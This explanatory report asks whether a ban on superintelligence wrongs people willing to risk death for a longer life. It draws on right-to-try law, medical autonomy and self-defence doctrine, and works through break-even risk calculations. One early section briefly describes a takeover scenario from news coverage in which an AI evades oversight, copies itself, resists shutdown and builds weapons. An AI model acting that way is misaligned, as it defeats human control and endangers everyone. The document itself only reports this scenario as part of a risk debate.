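# Consent, risk tolerance and the case against banning AI that might extend life

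## What is the argument over banning AI that might extend life?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Supporters hope it would cure diseases that are now incurable and perhaps end ageing. Many AI researchers think it could also kill every human being, so some campaigners and politicians want governments to ban it. Some people would accept a serious risk of death for a chance at a cure or a much longer life, and one objection to a ban is that it violates their right to take that chance.

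Suppose a sixty-year-old man with motor neurone disease has been given two years to live. He would accept a one-in-five chance of dying in an AI disaster if it meant that somebody built superintelligence in time to help him. His neighbour, who is thirty, healthy and has two small children, would not accept even a one-in-a-hundred chance. If they disagreed about an experimental drug, each could choose whether to take it. But a superintelligence able to kill him could also kill her and her children, and nobody knows how to build one that endangers only volunteers. If companies build it, she runs a risk she has refused, and if governments ban it, he dies without the chance he wanted.

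In this report, "the gamble" means building superintelligence in the hope of cures and much longer lives, despite a real chance that it kills everyone. The man is a willing person, someone who accepts the gamble on his own behalf, and his neighbour is a refuser. Illness does not reliably predict which of the two a person will be. The computer scientist Emma Pierson learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and she went into research hoping to use AI to detect cancer. Her June 2026 essay in The Atlantic is titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*.

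### The hoped-for cures

Much of medical research consists of thinking, such as working out what has gone wrong in a diseased cell, guessing which molecule might fix it, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Human scientists do this slowly, and their numbers are limited. Thousands of copies of an AI system better than the best biologists, running day and night, could do far more of it in a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects such a system to find cures for all diseases and therapies that return old people to youthful health. His examples include regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and killing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He weighs the dangers of AI against the 170,000 deaths that occur every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

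Company leaders promise something similar, and soon. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted large medical advances within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot reported his remarks under the headline *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told investors before the company's stock market flotation that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and some doctors called that timeline impossible.

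Forecasters with less commercial interest in AI expect smaller gains than the executives do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a panel polled in June and July 2026. The median expert put US life expectancy, now 79, at 95 years in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. "Rapid" means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, yet even that forecast falls far short of an end to ageing. Many panel members also doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. A gain that arrives in 2100 is also no use to a man with two years to live, who needs the executives' timetable to be roughly right.

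### The feared disaster

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals directly, and nobody has a method that guarantees what a trained system will pursue. Alignment is the work of making AI pursue what people intend. Owners can switch off a weak system that is misaligned, but one far more capable than they are might prevent them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, then develops a biological weapon or brings down the infrastructure people depend on. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build stronger AI faster than humans can follow, would leave people less time to notice the problem. People might also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

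*The Problem* (2024), by scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The institute campaigns against building such systems. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment. If that happens, "most people could die," he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause such a loss of control. By September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of it in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

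Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examines the estimates of that risk that 1,321 AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its expert panel's answers to a related question, collected in May and June 2026. The estimates from named individuals come from the two Axios articles.

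| Who | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | The same | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
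| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom" | No number; much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

These people are estimating different things, and the difference matters for the gamble. Disempowerment need not mean death, since a man with motor neurone disease might still be cured even if humanity had lost control of its future. The panel's definition of catastrophe includes extinction and many other outcomes, so an expert who gives catastrophe a 10% chance should give extinction no more than that, and probably much less.

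None of these numbers is based on a measurement. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess". In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such probabilities at all, arguing that the question hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In their mid-2024 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. That is a useful corrective to the headlines, but it does not contradict the 5% median, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about an existing problem such as misinformation.

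The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He also points out that lowering the chance of extinction by even 0.1% would save, in expectation, more than eight million lives. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die from all causes in seven weeks.

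### The argument for a right to gamble

The case for the willing person runs as follows.

1. Competent adults may accept grave risks for a chance to prolong their own lives.
2. Advanced AI offers such a chance.
3. A ban on advanced AI removes it.
4. The danger to other people does not defeat the right to take it.
5. So the ban wrongs the willing.

The fifth statement follows from the first four. Few people would dispute premise 1, since patients often choose dangerous operations. Premise 2 requires only a chance, which even the cautious forecasts allow. Premise 3 depends on what a ban would cover, because a law against superintelligence alone might still allow narrower medical AI.

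Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. In the best-known medical comparison, Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. This illustrates premise 1 well, but it doesn't support premise 4. Failed surgery kills only the patient, so the comparison can't show that the right still holds when others are in danger. Bostrom could answer that everyone is the patient, since ageing will kill us all ("if nobody builds it, everyone dies"). The neighbour might reply that she has perhaps fifty years before it does, and that she never asked for surgery. Bostrom argues from life expectancy and does not claim that anyone has a right to take the gamble.

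Some people make a stronger complaint, that anyone who slows AI down "is essentially letting people die". Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, describes the charge in those words in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, then disputes it. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI commentator Matthew Barnett have both made versions of it. The charge goes beyond premise 5 because it includes the deaths of people who would have refused the gamble.

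### Rational for me, my right, and everyone's risk

Supporters of the gamble often run together three claims: that it is rational for me, that I have a right to take it, and that I may make other people share it. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum does so in the space of two sentences. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* the author says that "we face the prospect of losing the world we know" in return for progress and prosperity, and then adds: "I am happy to take that trade." The loss falls on "we" and the acceptance comes from "I". (The trade there is a familiar world for a richer one, which is milder than the gamble, but the step is the same.)

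Whether the gamble is rational for someone depends partly on their risk tolerance, the highest chance of disaster they will accept for a given benefit. This is separate from their estimate of the risk. The man and his neighbour could agree that the chance of extinction is 10% and still disagree about the gamble, because he would accept up to 20% and she would not accept even 1%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in which 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Tolerance also depends on the alternative. Axios remarks in its article on the extinction debate that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. That is surely true of a healthy passenger, but a patient with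 months to live may accept far worse odds from a surgeon. This need not be foolish, because in Bostrom's model taking even high risks can raise life expectancy.

If the man has a right to gamble with his own life, other people must leave him free to do so even when they think he has chosen badly, much as a hospital must let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion. He can give informed consent, which is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what is at stake and able to refuse. He can do so even though researchers place the danger anywhere from 0% to 70%, just as patients in early drug trials can consent to unknown odds so long as they know that the odds are unknown. False precision threatens informed consent more than uncertainty does. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far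 narrower range than the researchers' own, probably because the models repeat published polls. A willing person who asked a chatbot and took "about 10%" as settled would misunderstand what he was agreeing to.

Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm ever comes. It cannot always be wrong, because drivers do it to pedestrians on every trip. But the man's consent, however well informed, only permits others to endanger him, not his neighbour.

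In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two replies to people who would accept the risk of AI for a chance at a longer life. The first is that the bet is a bad one, because superintelligence built in a rush would kill the same sick people its builders hoped to save. This argument relies on his near-certainty of disaster and would lose most of its force if the risk were 2%. The second is that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families, and certainly nobody has asked the families. This objection would still hold at 2%, though at some far lower risk the families' position would begin to resemble that of pedestrians, who bear a small risk from other people's driving without being asked.

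No company could get consent from all eight billion people, so a defender of the gamble who takes Yudkowsky's complaint seriously will look for a substitute. One is hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree if they were rational and informed. Pierson is an awkward case for this claim because she knows both the technology and the disease at first hand and still objects, though her objection is to the speed of AI in general. Another substitute is collective consent, which a vote or a legitimate institution gives on behalf of a whole group. The neighbour's parliament might overrule her this way, as parliaments overrule people who object to a nuclear power station, but it has no authority to consent for people in other countries, whom the same machine could also kill.

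## What do right-to-try laws and medical autonomy show?

Premise 1 in the argument for a right to gamble is that competent adults may accept grave risks for a chance to prolong their own lives. Doctors act on this principle every day. A surgeon may warn that one in ten patients die during an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. An oncologist who thinks a patient is foolish to refuse chemotherapy may argue with him but may not treat him by force.

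Part of the reason is that a person's body is their own. Cutting or injecting a competent adult without permission is normally an assault, however much good it does. Doctors also know only part of what the decision requires. A surgeon knows how often patients die from the operation, but the patient knows more about what she wants to do with five more years, how much pain she can bear and who relies on her. Whether those years are worth a one-in-ten chance of dying depends on these things, so two patients with the same tumour and the same odds can choose differently without either making a mistake.

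A patient who refuses treatment needs only to be left alone, while one who wants dangerous surgery needs a surgeon willing to operate. A patient who wants an unapproved drug needs a willing company and, in most countries, a regulator's permission as well. The American regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally requires three phases of human trials before a company may sell a drug. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn whether it is safe enough to keep testing. Phase II tests whether it works, in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III weighs its benefits against its risks in up to several thousand. The trials take years, so a patient with two years to live may die before they finish.

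### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs, a University of Virginia student, died of cancer in 2001 at 21, according to SCOTUSblog's history of the lawsuit named after her. She had tried and failed to get an experimental drug called Erbitux. The FDA approved it for her type of cancer in 2006 (Cato Institute, 2007).

Her father, Frank Burroughs, led a patients' group, the Abigail Alliance. In 2003 the group asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I. FDA officials refused, saying the proposal gave "almost total weight to the goal of early availability". The Alliance sued. It argued that the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take anyone's life or liberty without due process of law, protects a dying patient's access to such drugs. A district court dismissed the claim in 2004.

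In 2006, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the patients in their first appeal, *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*. Judge Judith Rogers relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a competent person's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. She argued that if the Constitution protects a choice that will end in death, it must also protect the choice to take a drug that might prevent death. She added that the patients were asking the government only to stop interfering, not to provide treatment or money.

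Rogers also appealed to history. Before 1906 Americans could buy almost any medicine they liked. Congress did not require companies to test new drugs for safety until 1938, or to show that they worked until 1962. Even today a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. The ruling did not order the release of any drugs, though. It sent the case back to the district court, where the FDA would have had to show that its policy served a compelling interest and restricted patients no more than necessary.

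The FDA never had to show this, because the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed the panel by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote for the majority, and Rogers dissented. Griffith thought the right the patients claimed was not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", which is the Supreme Court's test for fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list. American governments had regulated dangerous medicines since a Virginia act of 1736, and they had started regulating effectiveness late because reliable clinical trials were a twentieth-century invention.

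Griffith also denied that passing Phase I makes a drug safe for general use. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib had passed Phase I and reached a trial with more than 15,000 patients when the company withdrew it because people taking it were dying at a higher rate than people taking a placebo. The right to refuse treatment in *Cruzan* grew out of the old rule that forcing medicine on someone is battery. Griffith wrote that this rule gives nobody a right to obtain "a potentially harmful, and even fatal, commercial good". He therefore rejected Rogers's view that refusing a treatment and obtaining one are two forms of the same decision.

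The Alliance had also relied on three older legal doctrines, which the judges argued over at length:

| Doctrine | What the patients argued | What the majority answered |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A person facing death may break a rule to survive | Not when the legislature has already weighed the matter and decided |
| Interference with rescue | Anyone who blocks necessary aid is liable for the harm | Nobody knows that an unproven drug is necessary; only 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval |
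| Self-defence | A victim may take great risks in fighting off an attacker | Self-defence allows reasonable force, and taking a drug with no proven effect is not that |

Rogers replied that the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to press the brake even though he cannot know whether the car will stop in time. I think most readers would agree that hers is the stronger argument, since a 5% chance is worth a great deal to someone who has no other. She objected that the majority had used the dangers of the drugs to deny that any right existed. In her view, it should have recognised the right, which she never claimed was absolute, and then asked whether the dangers outweighed it.

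The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008, according to the docket on Certpool. The 2007 ruling is weak evidence against premise 1 because it settles only what the US Constitution requires. Griffith invited the patients to take their case to Congress. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy thought the full court had the law right but still found it "abhorrent" that a government would keep such drugs from the dying (*Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*).

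### What the Right to Try Act changed

Campaigners did go to the legislatures, and by 2018, 41 states had passed right-to-try laws, which let seriously ill patients seek treatments that regulators have not approved. In May of that year, President Trump signed a federal one. FDA's *Right to Try* sets out the federal law's conditions. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two points and may not take direct payment from the manufacturer for doing so. The patient, or a legal representative, must give written informed consent. The drug must have completed Phase I and still be in active development, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use or put its trials on hold. If a request meets these conditions, neither the FDA nor an ethics board reviews it, though the company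 can still refuse it.

Companies have supplied very few drugs under the federal right-to-try law. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from the law's passage to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency does not publish the number of patients who received them. Trump has said repeatedly that the law saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this when asked.

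One explanation is that the FDA was seldom the obstacle. Under its long-running expanded access program, doctors can request an unapproved drug for a single patient. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 such requests, or 99%. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to say no. The approval rate does not prove that every patient who wanted a drug could get it, because a doctor has no reason to apply once the company has refused. Many doctors also seem to prefer expanded access to right to try. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use right to try.

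The surgeon Jeffrey Singer supported the 2018 right-to-try law and now calls it a failure. In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, Singer (2026) mentions a patient named in the law who has ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. A year after the law passed, that patient still could not get treatment because companies declined to provide it. Companies worry about cost, lawsuits and a bad outcome that might complicate the drug's approval. Singer still thinks it would be wrong to force them. He wants to take away the FDA's power to block drugs and have independent bodies publish assessments of them, so that the decision rests with "the individuals who bear the risk".

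Montana has gone further than Congress. It widened its own law in 2023, and in 2025 legislators took up a bill to license clinics for experimental treatments, despite scepticism in both parties, as The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reported. The state launched the scheme in July 2026. A treatment must have completed Phase I, which can involve as few as ten healthy people, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026). The company pays $12,500 to apply to a review board and, if the board approves, sets its own price. In principle, anyone who gives informed consent and can pay is eligible, even if they are not dying.

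The board had approved its first drug by September. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) describes one of the people drawn to Montana, Niklas Anzinger, an investor in anti-ageing medicine whose residential community in Honduras houses a gene therapy clinic. He expects the board to receive at least ten applications within a year. In Washington, two Republicans have introduced a bill to cover treatments made for individual patients, including people whose diseases are severely debilitating but not fatal, according to Rossmann's *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (2026). The demand behind these laws has not faded. On 1 December 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Huntington’s patients shouldn’t need the FDA’s permission to take risks* (2026).

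Right-to-try laws need a different justification if they no longer require the patient to be dying. A terminal patient can argue that he has nothing else left to try, but a healthy fifty-year-old who buys a gene therapy hoping to age more slowly has to appeal to a broader principle about who may decide what goes into his body. People willing to accept the risks of superintelligence include both dying patients who want a cure and healthy people who want to live to 150.

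### Medical self-defence and pharmaceutical freedom

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made the best-known case for letting dying patients take unapproved drugs in a 2007 *Harvard Law Review* article on medical self-defence. He starts with two cases in which American law already allowed someone to kill to save her own life. A woman may shoot an intruder in her home if she reasonably fears for her life, even if he is insane and so not to blame. A woman whose late pregnancy threatens her life could have an abortion, even at a stage when the state could otherwise forbid it. Volokh then imagines a woman with a terminal illness who wants a drug that has passed Phase I trials. She too is trying to save her own life, and she doesn't need to kill anyone to do it. If the law allows the first two women to protect their lives, it is hard to see why it should stop the third.

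The Supreme Court overturned its main abortion precedents in 2022, which weakens the constitutional version of this argument. The moral comparison still holds, because few people think that a woman must die rather than end a pregnancy that is killing her. But the argument covers only people whose lives are in danger, so it helps the man with motor neurone disease much more than it helps the healthy fifty-year-old, unless ageing counts as such a danger.

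In her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan bases the broader principle on informed consent. Doctors may not force treatment on a competent patient for his own good, because the decision is his and he is usually the best judge of how a treatment fits into his life. Flanigan argues that both reasons apply equally when an official stops him from buying a drug for his own good. She would therefore let adults buy most medicines without a prescription, and would have regulators certify drugs and publish what they know about them instead of banning the ones they distrust.

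Flanigan's argument is a good answer to Griffith's distinction between refusal and access. Griffith was describing a legal tradition in which the two have different histories. Flanigan is asking why it is wrong to force treatment on someone. If it is wrong because it overrides a competent person's judgement about their own life, a ban on a willing sale also overrides that judgement. Forced treatment also invades the patient's body, which may make it worse than a ban without making the ban acceptable.

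Critics reply that desperate people cannot choose freely. Lurie told a Senate committee in 2016 that FDA oversight protects "desperate patients" from unnecessary risks. But desperation alone does not cancel consent. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger has not consented, because the mugger created the choice to profit from it, but a drug company did not cause the patient's cancer. Surgeons routinely accept consent from desperate people. Desperation can lead a patient to overrate a slim chance, and the remedy for that seems to be better information.

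The FDA turned down the Alliance's proposal in 2003 because good information is scarce after Phase I. Its officials pointed out that most experimental cancer drugs can be lethally toxic, and argued that patients can't weigh that danger without a reasonable estimate of how often a drug works. Flanigan and Singer could answer that patients can consent to unknown odds, as volunteers in early trials already do. But certifiers can assess only the evidence that exists, and a company that can sell its drug after testing it on ten people has less reason to pay for the large trials that would show whether it works.

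Scarce information also makes patients easier to exploit. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt dying patients from the drug laws in a case about laetrile, a worthless cancer remedy made from apricot kernels. The justices noted that "resourceful entrepreneurs" had long sold such cures. Defenders of access would rather punish fraud than ban honest sales. But punishing fraud is less effective here than in most markets, because dying patients rarely sue and sellers can market a poorly understood drug without lying about it.

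The hardest objection to answer concerns clinical trials. A patient in a trial may get a placebo, and few people would accept that chance if they could buy the drug elsewhere. If too many buy it, researchers cannot complete the trial, and later patients never learn whether the drug cures people or, like torcetrapib, kills them. The federal law largely avoids this problem because it covers only patients who cannot join a trial, and 21 listings in six and a half years are unlikely to have left many trials short of patients. Montana's scheme could draw many more patients away from trials if it grows.

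This worry is about the effect on patients other than the buyer, whereas the worries about desperation, information and exploitation are about protecting patients from their own choices. Someone who rejects every paternalistic law can still think the effect on other patients is a good reason to restrict access, and Flanigan's argument from informed consent does not address it.

Premise 1 still holds in a fairly strong form despite these objections. If a competent adult understands what is known and unknown about a treatment, has found a willing provider, and will bear the danger himself, the state needs a better reason to stop him than his own good.

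### A right against interference and a right to supply

Neither Rogers nor the 2018 Act gave patients a right to the drug itself. A right against interference obliges other people not to block the patient, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make the drug and hand it over. As Singer puts it, the right to try "ends where others' willingness begins".

In the case of AI, the distinction partly helps the willing person. He can say that he only wants the government not to interfere with companies that are eager to build superintelligence, just as the Alliance wanted the FDA not to interfere with companies that had drugs to sell. A ban is interference, so he can object to it without demanding that anybody build superintelligence.

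The right is also narrower than he might hope. If every AI company gave up the project tomorrow, for safety or any other reason, none of them would have violated it. So the right does not support the charge that a company that slows down is letting people die. It would not entitle him to a cure found by superintelligence either, because the company that owned the cure could withhold it or set a price he could not pay, as drug companies can in Montana.

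A practical difference is that right-to-try laws apply to drugs that already exist and that a small group of volunteers has already taken. Phase I trials work because a deadly drug kills only the volunteers who take it, whereas a superintelligence might also kill people who had not volunteered. The federal law also requires patients to have exhausted the approved options. It would be fair to ask anyone who says that only superintelligence can save him whether he has done the same.

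### Can self-defence endanger bystanders?

The larger problem with the analogy, as with the heart surgery comparison, is that right-to-try laws concern risks that fall mainly on the person who signs the form. Some medical treatments do endanger the public, but medicine handles those under different rules. Right-to-try laws can also damage clinical trials, but that damage is slow and indirect, and a government can limit it. A person willing to accept the risks of AI for a longer life needs a principle that would let him endanger bystanders to save himself, and right-to-try laws don't provide one.

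Rogers came close to this problem in her 2006 opinion for the D.C. Circuit panel. She pointed out that necessity sometimes lets a person in mortal danger override other people's rights. She cited *Mouse's Case* (1609), in which an English court held that it was lawful to throw another man's goods overboard to save a boat's passengers, and *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), in which a Vermont court held that a family caught in a storm could tie their boat to a stranger's dock. In both cases, the burden fell on other people's property. Rogers then noted the exception, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a dying cabin boy. The English court convicted them of murder because necessity did not justify taking an innocent life, even though they would probably have starved otherwise.

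Self-defence does allow killing, but Volokh's examples involve killing the source of the danger, such as an intruder who attacks a woman or a pregnancy that threatens the woman who carries it. Judith Jarvis Thomson drew the same line in her 1991 article "Self-Defense". On her view, you may kill a blameless person who is falling on you and will crush you, but you may not save yourself by using a bystander as a shield. The thirty-year-old neighbour is a bystander, because she did not cause the man's motor neurone disease and her death would do nothing to cure it.

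A defender of the gamble can point out that he proposes only to put bystanders at risk, not to kill them intentionally, and that self-defence allows some risk to others. A woman who fires at an attacker in the street may hit a passer-by, and American criminal law will often excuse her if she took reasonable care. Ambulances endanger pedestrians when they speed to a dying patient, and nearly everyone accepts this. So bystanders do not have an absolute right to be free from all risk created by other people's efforts to stay alive.

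The law excuses the woman, though, because the risk she created was small compared with the danger she faced and she had no safer way to save herself. It would not excuse her if she sprayed the street with bullets. A 1% chance of extinction is a one-in-a-hundred chance of death for the neighbour, each of her children and everyone else. No ambulance driver could justify imposing that risk to save one patient. The comparison with ambulances might hold if the risk were millions of times smaller, but very few of the people who warn about superintelligence, or who build it, think the risk is anywhere near that low.

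The defender might now count everyone the gamble could save, not just the man. This may be a serious argument, but it no longer relies on self-defence or on the willing person's right to decide about his own life. It justifies endangering the neighbour by the number of lives at stake, and a government that accepts it could equally count the lives that a ban would protect.

Flanigan did not mean her case for pharmaceutical freedom to cover choices that expose other people to deadly risks they have not accepted. In a 2014 article, she defended compulsory vaccination, although it overrides a person's choice about what enters their body. She argued that refusing a vaccine endangers bystanders in the same way as firing a gun into the air in a crowded place. One can doubt this comparison and still see that she limits her case in this way.

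If we treat humanity as a single patient, as Bostrom does, the neighbour is a patient rather than a bystander, but medical autonomy then protects her as much as it protects the man. Doctors may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the surgery would probably lengthen her life and the patient in the next bed is begging for it.

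## How much risk could a person reasonably accept for a much longer life?

Anyone facing a dangerous operation can work out whether it would lengthen their life on average if they know how long they can expect to live without it, how long they can expect to live if it succeeds, and how likely it is to kill them. The same calculation works for superintelligence. It covers only what the man with motor neurone disease and his neighbour could sensibly accept if each were choosing for themselves, not whether one person may put another at risk.

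### The break-even risk

Call the years a person can expect without the gamble L₀, and the years they can expect if it succeeds L₁. If the gamble kills them at once with probability p, then taking it gives them (1 − p) × L₁ years on average. This is an improvement when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

If a person has L₀ years left without a treatment and L₁ years if they survive it, the break-even risk is 1 − L₀/L₁. At that chance of death, accepting and refusing give the same expected number of years. For a patient with ten years left who could have forty after an operation, the break-even risk is 1 − 10/40, or 75%.

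Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years for the average person alive today, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who never aged and faced that risk every year would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom calls the assumption conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

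Individuals differ from the average, and the formula gives each of them a different answer:

| Person | Years left without the gamble | Break-even risk for 20 extra years | Break-even risk for a total of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with motor neurone disease | 2 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Someone of about 80 | 9 | 69% | 99% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| His neighbour | 50 | 29% | 96% |
| Someone of about 20 | 60 | 25% | 96% |

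Age greatly affects how much risk a person could reasonably accept for a gain of 20 years, but hardly matters for a gain of 1,400, because everyone's present life expectancy is tiny by comparison. The forecasters' panel described earlier expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Ten extra years would give the neighbour a break-even risk of 17%.

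The 20% risk the man would accept looks modest by this standard. With two years left, he breaks even at 20% if success gives him just two and a half years. But he has to be alive when the cure arrives. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of curing him in time, and the cure would give him 20 extra years. Then success gives him four years on average (a tenth of 22 plus nine-tenths of 2), and his break-even risk is 50%, down from 91% if the cure were certain.

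### Are a thousand extra years worth a thousand times as much as one?

The 97% figure assumes that 1,400 more years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40 more. Most people probably don't value their lives that way. Bostrom observes that few of us would accept a coin flip that would either kill us immediately or double our remaining years and add one more, even though that assumption implies we should.

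Economists often handle this by valuing T years at T^(1−g), where g is between 0 and 1. At g = 0 every year counts equally. As g rises, additional years lose value faster and the person becomes more cautious about risking the years they already have. The break-even risk becomes 1 − (L₀/L₁)^(1−g). Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value of g from studies of how people value length of life, which lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. At g = 0.9 it falls to about 30%, and it approaches zero as g approaches 1.

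The answer depends heavily on g, and nobody has good evidence about it for lives this long, since the studies presumably asked people about ordinary lifespans. People can guess their own g by asking what chance of death they would accept to double their remaining years. A g of 0.26 implies accepting a 40% chance, which seems high. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a g of about 0.85. But going from 40 years to 1,400 is a little over five doublings, so to be consistent, even this cautious person should accept a risk of up to 42% for the whole increase.

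The neighbour will not accept even a 1% risk. If she believed the promise of 1,400 years and cared only about the length of her own life, she would also have to refuse a one-in-500 risk of death to live twice as long. Very few people are that careful with their own lives. She more likely doubts the promise or cares about something besides how long she lives.

Impatience also lowers the break-even risk. Economists often reduce the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage, called a discount rate, for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's paper, years that are centuries away count for almost nothing. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years in present terms and one of 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even risk is only 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 72%.

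A self-interested person could therefore defend accepting a 30% risk as easily as a 97% risk. Both are well above the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence today and never having it, and success brought lives of 1,400 years, a person who thought only of their own lifespan would need a rather unusual attitude to risk to refuse at 5%.

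### Now or later

In practice, the alternative to launching superintelligence now is launching it later, when it may be safer, rather than never. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to Bostrom to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

Suppose that launching the AI today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that one more year of safety research would remove the risk. A patient with a 30% chance of dying within the year has a 90% chance of surviving to benefit if the AI is launched now and a 70% chance if it is launched in a year, so launching now is better for him. A healthy thirty-year-old has perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a given year, so waiting raises her chance of surviving to benefit from 90% to 99.9%. As a rule of thumb, a year's delay is worth it for a person if it lowers the risk by more than their chance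 of dying that year.

Most people are in the thirty-year-old's position. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. So in this example, waiting is the prudent choice for all but a small minority, who would do better to hurry.

Bostrom turns the same idea into a formula for the best delay. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. Expected life is longest if the launch happens after

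t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ] years,

or immediately if that number is negative. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, for instance, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of launching today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
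| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
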